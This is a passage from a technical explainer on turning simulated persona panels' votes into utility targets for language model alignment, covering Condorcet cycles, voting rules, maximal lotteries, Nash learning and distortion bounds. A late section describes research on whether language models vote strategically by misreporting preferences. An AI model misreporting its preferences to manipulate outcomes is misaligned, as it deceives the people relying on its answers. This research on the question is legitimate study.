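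Their test used the 200 personas built from interviews, with GPT-4o-mini generating the answers. Each persona had a utility function with 2,880 feature weights, and the researchers treated the average of the 200 functions as the true one. With 200,000 simulated votes, the sign estimator came much closer to the direction of the average weights but was still some way off. The researchers then artificially widened the differences among the personas.

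| Variance among personas | Angle, pooled fit | Angle, sign estimator | Pairs misordered, pooled fit | Pairs misordered, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The personas' utilities did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method can tolerate some departure from it. But this panel was much less divided than the 70–30 example, since two personas' probabilities for the same pair differed by only 10 points on average. Stretching all the differences by the same factor also does not test how the method handles a small group with extreme views. The benchmark is an average of log-odds utilities, which already gives more weight to personas that GPT-4o-mini plays consistently. The sign estimator approximated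 that average better than the usual fit did, but the experiment did not test whether the average is a good target.

Aouad and colleagues also tried a method that keeps track of who gave each answer: the clustering procedure from Chakraborty and colleagues' maximin work, which sorts users into groups and fits one model per group. Two groups gave better results than a single pooled fit. Three and five groups did worse than two, perhaps because each model had fewer votes to learn from. The sign estimator did better than all of them.

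### How many answers does a separate fit need?

The direct way to get the average of separate fits is to fit each persona separately, which requires many answers from each one. Linking 373 outcomes into one scale takes at least 372 comparisons per persona. The simulated assembly collected 76,476 votes, enough to reach that minimum for about 205 personas. If each comparison needed ten repetitions, the number Mazeika and colleagues use to measure a model's own utilities, the same number of votes would cover only 20 personas. Aouad and colleagues used almost 8.8 million judgments to fit their 200 personas separately, even though each judgment was a probability, which replaces repeated choices.

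A bigger budget would not make separate fits possible for the simulated assembly, because it draws new personas for every question.

Asking each persona at least two questions would recover part of the missing information. In the 70–30 example, suppose each persona answers the question about A and B twice. If all personas were alike and chose A 51.7% of the time, both answers would be A in 26.7% of cases. On the actual panel this happens in 37.4% of cases, because the 70% mostly repeat their answers, and the excess shows that the panel contains different kinds of persona. Halpern and colleagues review theoretical work showing that a developer cannot determine which option an egalitarian rule would favor from a single comparison per person, but can identify the whole distribution of preferences from two comparisons per person under mild conditions. Those results assume that utility is a weighted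 sum of known features. A developer who keeps each persona for two or more questions could at least check whether pooling has changed the target. This would take little extra work, since the profiles already exist and each additional question requires only another prompt.

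## What happens when the panel's majority votes form a cycle?

A panel's majority votes can form a cycle even when every persona ranks the outcomes consistently. Suppose a panel has three groups of equal size. The first ranks the outcomes X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. The first and third groups prefer X to Y, the first and second prefer Y to Z, and the second and third prefer Z to X. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785.

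No utilities can reproduce these majorities, because X would need a higher utility than Y, Y a higher one than Z, and Z a higher one than X. Each outcome has a Borda score of 0.5, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same utility and predicts an even split on every pair. Someone who saw only the fitted utilities would conclude that the panel was indifferent, even though none of its members are.

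A network that learns the shares directly can avoid this error. Its training doesn't require the shares for the three pairs to be consistent with one another, so it can give X 67% against Y, Y 67% against Z and Z 67% against X. Its preferences are then cyclic, and its advice depends on the order of the questions. If a user compares two of the outcomes, then compares the winner with the third, the third will usually win, whichever outcome it is.

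### Which majorities can utilities represent?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when there are no ties, a reward model can capture a group's preferences if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. A reward model captures the group's preferences if, for every pair of responses, it gives the higher score to the one the majority prefers, whatever the size of the majority. The result applies equally to utilities. Without a cycle, the majority preferences rank all the responses in a single order, and any set of descending numbers represents it.

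To find out whether the majority votes form a cycle, it is enough to look for cycles of three outcomes. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If a majority prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If a majority prefers A to C, then A, C and D form one. The same step shortens any longer cycle. The 373 outcomes in the simulated assembly of Mazeika and colleagues form about 8.6 million triples. The assembly voted on only 18% of the pairs, so if the researchers chose those pairs at random, about 53,000 triples have votes on all three of their pairs.

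Liu, Long and colleagues then argue that cycles are almost certain when the list of responses is long. With n responses and at least three voters, they prove that

$$P(\text{cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The first version of the theorem assumes that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Social choice theorists call this assumption impartial culture. The second version uses the Luce model, in which each response has a weight. A voter builds a ranking from the top, choosing each next response with a probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between fixed limits, and the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of voters.

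These assumptions leave out ideology. In both models, a voter's first choice gives no information about how that voter orders the other responses. In reality, someone who puts a high carbon tax first probably prefers a low tax to none. The models' voters also differ only by chance. Under the Luce model, a large enough electorate would prefer the response with the higher weight in every pair, so its majorities could not cycle unless some weights were equal. Under impartial culture, it would be almost evenly divided on every pair. The bound therefore describes how often a small group of voters produces a cycle when the population they are drawn from has none.

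### How often do real electorates cycle?

Real electorates rarely have cycles. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used national surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, with about 1,730 respondents per election on average. They converted respondents' ratings of parties or candidates on an 11-point scale into rankings. They found a Condorcet winner in all 212 parliamentary elections. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had a cycle that left no Condorcet winner, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted respondents to correct for groups under-represented in the survey. Of the 8,099 triples of parties or candidates in the data, five formed a cycle.

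Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted Condorcet winners in actual ranked ballots and in polls from a free online voting service.

| Source | Number of elections or polls | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australia | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The online polls most resemble a simulated panel because they are small. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Some of the 26% without one may have had ties instead of cycles, since an option that ties with a rival doesn't count as a Condorcet winner.

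Barbaro and Kurella attribute the lack of cycles to ideology. If all the options lie on one scale, such as left to right, and voters prefer options closer to their own position, nobody ranks the middle option of any three last, so the majorities cannot cycle. Real voters fit this pattern only roughly, but that is usually enough to prevent a cycle. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15 respondents out of 938, and the VVD beat the Greens by 8. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. But only about 50 respondents ranked the Greens above the VVD and the VVD above D66, the one strict ranking that counted towards both reversals, so resampling was very unlikely to produce the cycle.

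The carbon tax outcomes also lie on one scale, from no tax to a high tax, and none of the three groups in the earlier example ranked the low tax last. A list that mixes taxes, global poverty and kayaks has no such scale. Rankings of cities by different indicators have a similar problem. Boehmer and Schaar found a Condorcet winner in 37% of city elections. In another 28%, some city lost to no rival but tied with at least one. In the remaining third or so, every city lost to some other city, which is possible only if there is a cycle.

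As of October 2026, there appears to be no published count of cycles in a simulated panel. Such a panel might have fewer cycles than a human one, because personas with similar profiles give more similar answers than people do. It might also have more, because its list of outcomes is mixed and each question gets few votes.

### Separating real cycles from sampling noise

A small panel produces some cycles by chance. Suppose the population is evenly split on all three pairs in a triple of options, different personas vote on each pair, and there are no ties. The three majority votes then have eight equally likely combinations of results, two of which are cycles, so a quarter of such triples would cycle even though the population has no majority preference. If the same personas vote on all three pairs, and each has a random but consistent ranking, the rate falls to about 9% for a large panel.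 The simulated assembly used new personas for each question, so this lower rate does not apply to it.

Chance can also produce cycles when the population has a clear order. Suppose 60% of the population prefers X to Y, 60% prefers Y to Z and 70% prefers X to Z. If a new set of six personas votes on each pair, the majorities form a cycle 4.5% of the time. If all 53,000 triples in the simulated assembly were like this one, about 2,400 would form false cycles.

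A researcher could test for real cycles by listing the triples that seem to cycle in the existing votes, then asking new personas about all three pairs in both orders and counting only the new answers. A triple that cycled by luck the first time probably won't do so again. With 100 new personas, a reasonable rule would accept a cycle only if at least 59 favoured the winning side of each pair. An evenly split group would give a majority that large to a given side of one pair about 4% of the time, and would very rarely do so on all three pairs. However, a triple with two clear majorities and one evenly split pair could pass about 4% of the time, so a researcher who tests thousands of triples needs a stricter threshold. If the real majorities are only 55%, detecting a cycle reliably takes about 1,000 personas.

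Barbaro and Kurella's method provides a further check. For each election, they drew 10,000 new samples from the respondents, allowing the same respondent to appear more than once, and recorded how often a cycle appeared. Even for Peru, 73.9% of the samples had no cycle. A researcher applying this method to personas should resample whole personas, not separate votes, to keep each persona's three answers together.

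This method also does not address simulated citizens whose own preferences are inconsistent. A citizen may prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and many such citizens could produce a cycle in the panel's majorities even without a conflict between consistent groups. Counting the cycles within each citizen's preferences would show whether this is happening. Repeating the test with a different simulating model would show whether the panel's cycle depends on the model.

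*On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* examines whether a sample's majorities match those of its population, using samples drawn from national election surveys in Germany, France and the United States. It also finds that the samples rarely contain cycles. A sample without a cycle can still differ from the population's majority order, since a small panel can easily reverse a narrow majority without creating a cycle.

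### Breaking the cycle with a fixed rule

If a cycle is real, a target that ranks the outcomes must contradict at least one majority. A 2022 Oakland school board election shows how much the choice of rule can matter. According to Todd and Volić, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick head-to-head by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

If every voter ranks every candidate, Borda's rule orders the candidates by the sum of their pairwise margins. Resnick's total is 557 − 299 = 258, Hutchinson's is 299 − 46 = 253 and Manigo's is −511, so Resnick wins by five. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the vote shares would give the same order. Fitted to the majority labels, it would give all three the same utility, because each candidate won one contest and lost one.

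Other rules use the margins differently. Minimax chooses Hutchinson, the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. It accepts Resnick over Manigo, then Hutchinson over Resnick, and rejects Manigo over Hutchinson, which gives the order Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo. Kemeny's rule, which the sign estimator follows, gives the same order because it contradicts only the 46-vote majority for Manigo over Hutchinson.

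Todd and Volić compared several rules on the 16 real elections without a Condorcet winner. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's method (which compares candidates by their strongest chains of victories) chose the same winner in 14 of them, and minimax tied in the other two. Todd and Volić's own rule, BallotRank, ranks candidates by how much time a traveller would spend at each while moving at random from candidates to those who beat them. Larger margins make a move more likely, and the traveller has some chance of staying at a candidate with large victories. BallotRank agreed with the other three rules in only six elections. Todd and Volić consider this difference an advantage because BallotRank uses more of the information in the votes.

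Ranked pairs suits a simulated panel because it gives a complete order, which utility control needs, and rejects the smaller majorities first. If every pair has the same number of votes, those are also the majorities most likely to be sampling errors. But if three equal groups produce the cycle, the majorities are all the same size, so any strict order the rule gives is arbitrary.

### What is a maximal lottery?

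Another option is to choose an outcome at random, with probabilities that depend on the votes. Let M(x, y) be the margin for x over y, meaning the share of the panel that prefers x minus the share that prefers y. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p that satisfies

$$\sum_x \sum_y p(x)\,q(y)\,M(x,y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every rival lottery } q$$

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. If we draw one outcome from it and another from any rival lottery, on average at least as many panel members prefer the first to the second as prefer the second to the first. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn later developed it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as an aggregation rule for training language models.

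The lottery is also the solution to a game. Two players each secretly choose an outcome, and the panel votes between the two outcomes. The player whose outcome wins gains points equal to the vote margin, and the other player loses the same number. A player who draws from a maximal lottery never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a strategy exists, and a computer can find it by linear programming.

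Three outcomes are simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose X beats Y by a margin of a, Y beats Z by b and Z beats X by c. The lottery has to break even against each outcome:

$$c\,p_Z = a\,p_Y, \qquad a\,p_X = b\,p_Z, \qquad b\,p_Y = c\,p_X$$

The solution is

$$p_X = \frac{b}{a+b+c}, \qquad p_Y = \frac{c}{a+b+c}, \qquad p_Z = \frac{a}{a+b+c}$$

Each outcome's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the example with three equal groups, every margin is one third, so each outcome gets a probability of one third. In Oakland, Hutchinson gets 62% (557/902), Manigo gets 33%, and Resnick, the Borda winner, gets 5%.

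Strangely, under this formula a candidate's probability can fall when he wins a matchup by more votes. If Hutchinson had beaten Resnick by 599 votes instead of 299, his probability would have fallen from 62% to 46%, and Manigo's would have risen from 33% to 50%. Extra support for Hutchinson over Resnick raises Manigo's probability because she is the one who beats Hutchinson.

The maximal lottery gives a Condorcet winner a probability of 100%, however narrow its victories are, so it always chooses the low tax on the carbon tax panel. The probabilities can jump when a cycle disappears. If 24 Oakland voters had moved Hutchinson above Manigo, he would have beaten both rivals. His probability would have risen to 100%, and Manigo's would have dropped to zero.

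Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of an outcome do not disturb the lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are. So if a developer includes reworded versions of an outcome, every persona must treat them as identical for the lottery to avoid the problem that affects Borda scores.

### How does Nash learning from human feedback work?

The linear program needs a fixed list of outcomes, but a language model can produce an almost unlimited number of answers. Munos, Valko and colleagues extend the game to this setting in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. This model can represent cycles. It also depends less on which pairs the annotators compared, because it doesn't have to place every answer on one scale.

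The language model then plays against other versions of itself. For each prompt, the current model and an opponent each write an answer. The training reward is the preference model's estimate of how likely the current model's answer is to be better. The opponent is a blend of the current and original models in one version of the algorithm, and an approximate average of past models in another. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy. With one prompt, a fixed list of answers and no other terms in the objective, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

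Munos and colleagues illustrate the advantage with three answers and three types of people. Each type has a firm preference on one pair and is indifferent on the other two, and the pooled preferences form a cycle. If one type makes up 32.3% of the population and the other two 33.8% each, training against a reward model produces the same answer every time, but a tiny change in the mix switches it to a different answer. The Nash solution gives two answers a probability of 33.8% each and the third 32.3%, and these probabilities change only slightly with the mix. This stability holds while the cycle lasts but not at the point where it breaks, as the Oakland example shows.

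In practice, the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, writes the value of the game for a given prompt as

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π and π′ are the two players' policies, and π_ref is the original model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

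When there are only two outcomes and a share s of the panel prefers the first, training adds (s − ½)/τ to the model's original log-odds of choosing it. If s is 60% and τ is 0.05, a model that originally chose the first outcome half the time would now choose it 88% of the time. A model that originally chose it 10% of the time would reach only 45%, so it would still choose the minority's preferred outcome more often. This is a problem for utility control, which is meant to replace the model's original preferences. A weaker penalty would reduce the problem but would move the model closer to always choosing the majority's preferred outcome.

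Liu, Long and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that, without ties or a penalty, the equilibrium mixes several responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Under the Luce model with bounded weights, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the list of n responses grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for three voters and 1/n for any even number of voters. This result relies on the same assumptions as their bound on cycles. If a simulated panel resembles the electorates that Barbaro and Kurella studied, it will nearly always have a Condorcet winner, and unpenalised Nash learning will then always choose that winner.

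### Can a lottery serve as a utility target?

A maximal lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, but using the logarithms of these probabilities as utilities can contradict majority votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model with these utilities would choose x over y with probability p(x)/(p(x) + p(y)). In Oakland, it would choose Manigo over Resnick 87% of the time, although Resnick beat Manigo by 557 votes, the largest margin of the three. It would also choose Hutchinson over Manigo 65% of the time, although Manigo beat Hutchinson. These utilities contradict two of the three majorities, whereas ranked pairs contradicts only the one with the smallest margin.

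Applying the lottery to each pair separately doesn't remove the cycle. With only two outcomes, the one with majority support is the Condorcet winner and gets a probability of 1, so the target is the same set of majority labels that formed the cycle.

Many outcomes would also have no usable utility. When there are no ties, every outcome outside the top cycle gets a probability of zero, and an outcome inside it sometimes does too. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example in which four responses form one cycle, and the unique equilibrium gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth zero. If a panel's list of 373 outcomes had a top cycle of three, the lottery would not rank the other 370 against each other.

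A lottery is better suited to an open question, such as which of several listed policies a government should adopt. A developer could train the model to name each policy as often as the lottery would pick it. The training questions would cover whole lists instead of pairs, and the right answer would depend on which options were listed. If a user asked about the Oakland candidates and left out Manigo, the right answer under the lottery would be Hutchinson every time. If the user left out Hutchinson instead, it would be Resnick, who had a 5% chance when all three were listed.

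## How much is lost when the panel only votes?

Every voting rule, including the maximal lottery, works from the panel's choices. A single choice between two outcomes shows which one a persona prefers but not by how much. Repeated choices would reveal more, but most personas in the simulated assembly answered only one question, so each vote share mixes strong and weak preferences.

Halpern and colleagues note that vote shares reliably identify the outcome with the higher average utility only if the probability of choosing an outcome rises linearly with the utility gap. In that case, averaging the personas' probabilities would also average their utilities. The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so a pooled fit undercounts strong preferences.

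Suppose a town can fund one of many projects, including a clinic for an illness that 18.7% of residents have. The patients give the clinic a utility of 1 and every other project 0. The other residents give the clinic 0 and every other project 0.1. Everyone's choices are noisy, and a resident choosing between outcomes worth 1 and 0 picks the wrong one 1% of the time.

In a vote between the clinic and any other project, 99% of patients and 38.7% of the other residents choose the clinic, exactly half the town in total. Votes between two other projects also split evenly, because nobody prefers one to the other. Every share is therefore 50%, even though the clinic has an average utility of 0.187 and each other project has 0.081. The shares would be the same if the patients needed a library instead, so a rule that uses only the shares can't do better than picking a project at random.

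### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use a population like this town to measure how much a voting rule can lose. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that voters choose by Bradley and Terry's formula, with each utility gap multiplied by β. This number is the sharpness of the choices, and it is the same for everyone. The distortion of a rule f is then

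$$\text{dist}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{highest average utility of any outcome}}{\text{average utility that } f \text{ delivers}}$$

as the number of voters grows without limit. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always achieves the best average, and a distortion of 2 that it delivers only half of it in the worst case.

If each voter answers one question and the list of outcomes is long, Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a distortion below

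$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Maximal lotteries and Nash learning achieve exactly this bound. Standard reward learning, which follows Borda's rule, does worse. Its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and never more than D(β) squared. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, is equivalent to standard reward learning in this analysis.

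| Sharpness β | Chance of choosing the worst outcome over the best | Guarantee for Nash learning | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof for Nash learning has one main step. For utility gaps from 0 to 1, the largest possible, the logistic curve lies below its tangent at 0 and above the straight line joining its endpoints. The tangent is D(β) times as steep as that line, so if at least half the votes favour y over x, the average utility of y is at least 1/D(β) times that of x. For β = 4.6, that is 43%. A draw from a maximal lottery wins at least half the votes on average against any outcome, including the one with the highest average utility, so the guarantee applies to the draw. A Borda winner may lose a direct vote against that outcome, so the proof for Borda uses the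 same step twice, which squares the bound.

The table shows that noisier voters allow better guarantees. If voters always choose the outcome they prefer, the worst case gets worse as the list of outcomes grows. Gölz and colleagues cite earlier results in which the distortion of even randomised rules grows at least with the square root of the number of outcomes, and Borda's distortion is infinite. These weaker guarantees apply when a developer runs the personas at a temperature of 0.

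### What if the model must stay close to its starting point?

Developers usually limit how far training can move a language model from its original behaviour. Under such a limit, Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy within the same limit. Nash learning keeps its guarantee of D(β) for any starting model and any limit, while the distortion of standard reward learning can grow exponentially with β.

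The construction has three outcomes. Most voters give C a utility of 1, A a utility of 1/β and B a utility of 0. A small minority gives B a utility of 1 and the others 0. Almost all the comparisons involve C, which nearly always wins. If the minority is just large enough, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so the reward model scores B above A. This ranking would do no harm if the trained model could choose C, but the original model almost never produces C and the limit keeps C rare, so training moves the model to B.

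With β = 4.6, a minority of just over 3.3% is enough, and A's average utility is then about 6.4 times B's. With β = 10, a minority of about 0.016% is enough, and the ratio is about 640.

If the two outcomes in a comparison aren't drawn independently, the distortion of reward learning has no upper limit for any given β. This matters in practice because many systems choose comparisons adaptively. Gölz and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes and samples new and highly ranked models more often. The Borda bound also wouldn't apply if a developer asked a simulated panel mostly about outcomes with similar scores.

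The results without a limit are more relevant to the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues. Their second loss kept the model's processing of ordinary text close to the original, but it didn't directly restrict the model's choices between outcomes.

### What does a worst-case ratio mean for an ordinary panel?

The carbon tax panel loses nothing at the sharpness that gives a distortion of 2.34, so that figure doesn't mean that a typical panel loses more than half the available utility. In the earlier vote counts, every persona always picked its preferred outcome, and 65% chose the low tax over the high one. If the personas instead choose with β = 4.6, on utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the high tax beats the low tax with 53% of votes and no tax with 55%, and it also has the highest average utility. Group 2 votes for it almost every time, while Groups 1 and 3 have weaker preferences and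 often choose it by chance.

When β is above about 6.5, the low tax wins again. It scores 41 points out of a possible 53.75, so the maximum is 1.31 times its score. Noise helps here, but it also narrows majorities. At β = 4.6, a panel needs about 600 votes between the high tax and the low tax for its majority to be right 95% of the time.

The ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts. In the town with the clinic, choosing another project loses more than half the best average utility, but that loss is only about a tenth of the scale. Adding 0.5 to everyone's utilities would extend the scale past 1 and lower the ratio from 2.3 to about 1.2, but the votes and the loss would stay the same. A developer should therefore look at the likely loss in utility as well as the ratio.

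The guarantee assumes that β is the same for every persona. If β varies, the guarantee applies to utilities measured in units of each persona's own noise, as utilities from separate fits are. It also covers only the outcome or lottery that a rule selects, while utility control needs an order over the whole list.

Later work may support a less harsh verdict on reward learning. A 2026 follow-up co-authored by Haghtalab calls the standard method "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its title.

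### When do votes come close to the best average?

The worst losses from voting occur only when there is an unfavourable link between what people prefer and how much they care. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) studies large populations without such a link and reaches a conclusion much more favourable to voting.

His main model makes no assumption about where voters' rankings come from. Each voter's utilities are drawn at random from a distribution that is the same for everybody, then assigned in order of the ranking, with the largest going to the voter's favourite outcome. They are also multiplied by a random scale factor that is unrelated to the ranking. The average utility of an outcome to a voter therefore depends only on its place in that voter's ranking. A scoring rule, which awards a fixed number of points for each place, can use these averages as its points. As the population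 grows, the chance that its winner is practically as good as the best outcome approaches 100%.

With three outcomes and a symmetric distribution, the right points for each place are equally spaced, which is Borda's rule. With more outcomes, they depend on the distribution. For seven outcomes and a normal distribution, on a scale from 1 to −1, the top four places should get 1, 0.56, 0.26 and 0, compared with Borda's 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. People with such utilities feel strongly about their best and worst outcomes and less strongly about those in between.

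Pivato proves a similar result for approval voting, in which voters name every outcome they find good enough and the one with the most approvals wins. The result covers polarised populations, where each voter likes some outcomes and dislikes the rest, and voters may differ in how many they like.

He also gives a condition under which majority voting is reliable. If the average utility gap between two outcomes is larger than the standard deviation of that gap across voters, the majority always favours the outcome with the higher average. On the carbon tax panel, the average gap between the high and low taxes is 12.75 points and the standard deviation is 42, so the condition is not met. When choices are noise-free, the majority favours the tax with the lower average utility.

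That panel also violates the assumption behind the scoring rules. Everyone in Group 2 has the same ranking and much stronger preferences than the other groups, so Borda's rule picks the low tax. Pivato states that his model excludes cases where voters with one ranking have stronger preferences than the rest. People worry about intense minorities on many political questions, so the assumption needs checking. A developer could test it by putting many questions to a few dozen personas and seeing whether those with one ranking have systematically larger utility gaps.

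Having many voters can also cancel errors in their utilities. In one of Pivato's examples, which allows random errors and unknown scale factors, 600,000 voters are enough to give a 99% probability that the winner's average utility is below the best average by at most about 1% of the utility range. Generating that many personas is possible, but the result requires independent errors, and personas played by the same language model probably share many of theirs.

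### What can richer questions add?

Asking each persona two questions, which exposed hidden disagreement in the 70–30 example, can also help find the best outcome. Suppose each resident of the town compares the clinic with two other projects, with independent noise in each comparison. If every resident were indifferent, 25% would choose the clinic both times. Instead, 31% would, because the patients nearly always choose it. No other project shows this excess, so the answers now distinguish the clinic from the other projects.

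The developer has to use a rule that accounts for which answers came from the same persona. Gölz and colleagues show that Borda's rule and maximal lotteries have the same lower bound on distortion however many questions each voter answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related result that, without information about who answered, no fit that minimises an average loss over the votes can consistently estimate how much preferences vary between people.

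The theory that two comparisons per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences also assumes that nobody cares more overall than anyone else. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), a voter's utility is a weighted sum of features, and every voter's vector of weights has the same geometric length.

Asking for the best of three outcomes reveals how opinions about different outcomes are correlated. Suppose a panel compares no tax with two nearly identical versions of a high tax and splits evenly on every pair. If personas judge the two versions alike, about half the panel will choose no tax first and about a quarter will choose each version of the high tax. If opinions on the three were unrelated, each would get a third. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices can't capture such correlations when utilities follow a joint normal distribution.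 Halpern and colleagues report that best-of-three answers identify the model almost completely under suitable conditions. In this model, the majority already favours the outcome with the higher average utility, so best-of-three answers help by showing the size of the gaps and the spread of opinion.

People's response times can also indicate how strongly they feel, according to research that Halpern and colleagues review. This is unlikely to work for personas, because a language model that answers with a single letter does about the same amount of computation whether the choice is easy or hard. The probability it assigns to each letter is a more natural measure, but it again reflects the model's own certainty, not how strongly the persona feels.

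Stated valuations, such as ratings from 0 to 100, measure intensity directly and need only one question per outcome. But Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that two raters using the same scale may not mean the same thing by a score of 70.

Lotteries give the numbers a clearer meaning. A developer can ask whether a persona prefers a low tax for certain to a gamble between its favourite and least favourite outcomes, and vary the odds until the persona is indifferent. In the carbon tax example, Group 1 would be indifferent at an 80% chance of its favourite and Group 2 at 30%. Five questions, each halving the remaining range, locate the point of indifference to within about three percentage points if the answers are consistent. For a list of 373 outcomes, this takes about 1,850 questions per persona.

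These odds are the persona's utilities on a scale from its worst outcome to its best, so they have the same limitation as range normalisation. They show that Group 2 cares much more about moving from a low tax to a high one than about moving from no tax to a low one, but not that it cares more about the whole issue than Group 3 does.

### Honest valuations in a citizens' assembly

Asking people how strongly they feel gives them a reason to exaggerate. Economists have proposed charging people money for influence, but then the rich can buy more of it. Other schemes give everyone an equal budget of voting points to spread over several decisions. *An Incentive-Compatible Utilitarian Voting Procedure for Permanent Citizens' Assemblies* (Ghosh and Pivato, 2025) proposes reducing members' chance of keeping their seat as they use more influence.

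In this procedure, a randomly selected committee makes an endless series of decisions. Each member reports how much they value each option, and the option with the highest total wins. Before the next decision, each member may be removed and replaced by someone chosen at random. The probability of removal is proportional to what economists call the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves tax. In the best-known version, each member's tax equals the loss their report imposes on everyone else, so it is zero for anyone whose report didn't change the result.

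Suppose two members each value a park at 0.3 and a road at 0, and a third values the road at 0.5 and the park at 0. If all three are honest, the park wins by 0.6 to 0.5. Each of its two supporters gives up 0.2 in expected future influence, because without that member's report the road would have won and the other two members would have had 0.5 between them instead of 0.3. The third member gives up nothing. If the third member claims that the road is worth 0.9, the road wins and the others lose 0.6 between them. The third member then gains 0.5 but gives up 0.6 in expected future influence, so exaggerating leaves that member worse off. If the road were really worth 0.8 to that member, an honest report would win the vote and the gain would exceed the 0.6 loss of influence.

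Ghosh and Pivato prove that, under some approximations, each member does best by reporting honestly when the others do, provided that members care enough about future decisions. The committee then always chooses the option with the highest total utility for its members. They assume that everyone's preferences are independent draws from one known distribution, so a seat is worth the same to every member, which puts their reports on a common scale. An assembly with a permanent minority that expects to lose most votes would not meet this assumption.

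### Do personas need incentives?

A persona has no seat to lose and won't live under the policy it chooses. A developer could tell the persona in the prompt that it could lose a future seat, but Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better for causes they ranked highly, which gives little reason to expect a fictional penalty to work like a real one.

Personas might still vote strategically, either because the simulating model works out how to win or because it imitates a citizen who would vote that way. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, under any rule without randomness or a dictator, some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences if at least three outcomes can win. On the carbon tax panel, some personas in Group 1 could make their favourite, no tax, the Borda winner by falsely ranking the high tax second.

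*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that could measure whether language models exploit these opportunities. It contains 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates, across five voting rules. In half of them, the voter played by the model can get a better result by misreporting its preferences. The model receives its true ranking, everyone else's ballots and the rule, and a program checks every possible ballot to find the best one. Of the four versions of the prompt, one asks for sincerity, one asks for the best result, one stresses the importance of honest voting, and one casts the model as an expert in voting theory.

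The paper reports baselines but no language-model results, so it doesn't answer the question yet. A voter who picks valid ballots at random improves the result in 22% of the elections where improvement is possible, so a model would have to do clearly better than that to show strategic skill. Even a high score would only show that a model can manipulate an election when it knows all the other ballots.

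Evidence from other settings suggests that language models are fairly honest by default. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, studied procedures that pair participants according to the preferences they report. In comparable versions of two of these procedures, language models reported their true preferences much more often than human subjects did. But a procedure in which lying never helps a participant did not always produce more honesty than one in which it sometimes does. The models' honesty therefore seems to depend only partly on incentives.

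The format of the question may also matter. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reviews laboratory studies in which people bid more honestly in an auction with a steadily rising price than in a sealed-bid auction with the same underlying rule. According to its title, language models reproduce the human ordering of auction formats. Personas asked for valuations might likewise exaggerate more under some formats than others.

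Personas in the simulated assembly had little opportunity to vote strategically, because each compared two outcomes without seeing anyone else's vote. A developer who asks for valuations can also limit strategic answers by not telling personas how their answers will be combined. Putting the same questions to a second group that knows the aggregation rule would show whether knowing it changes the answers.

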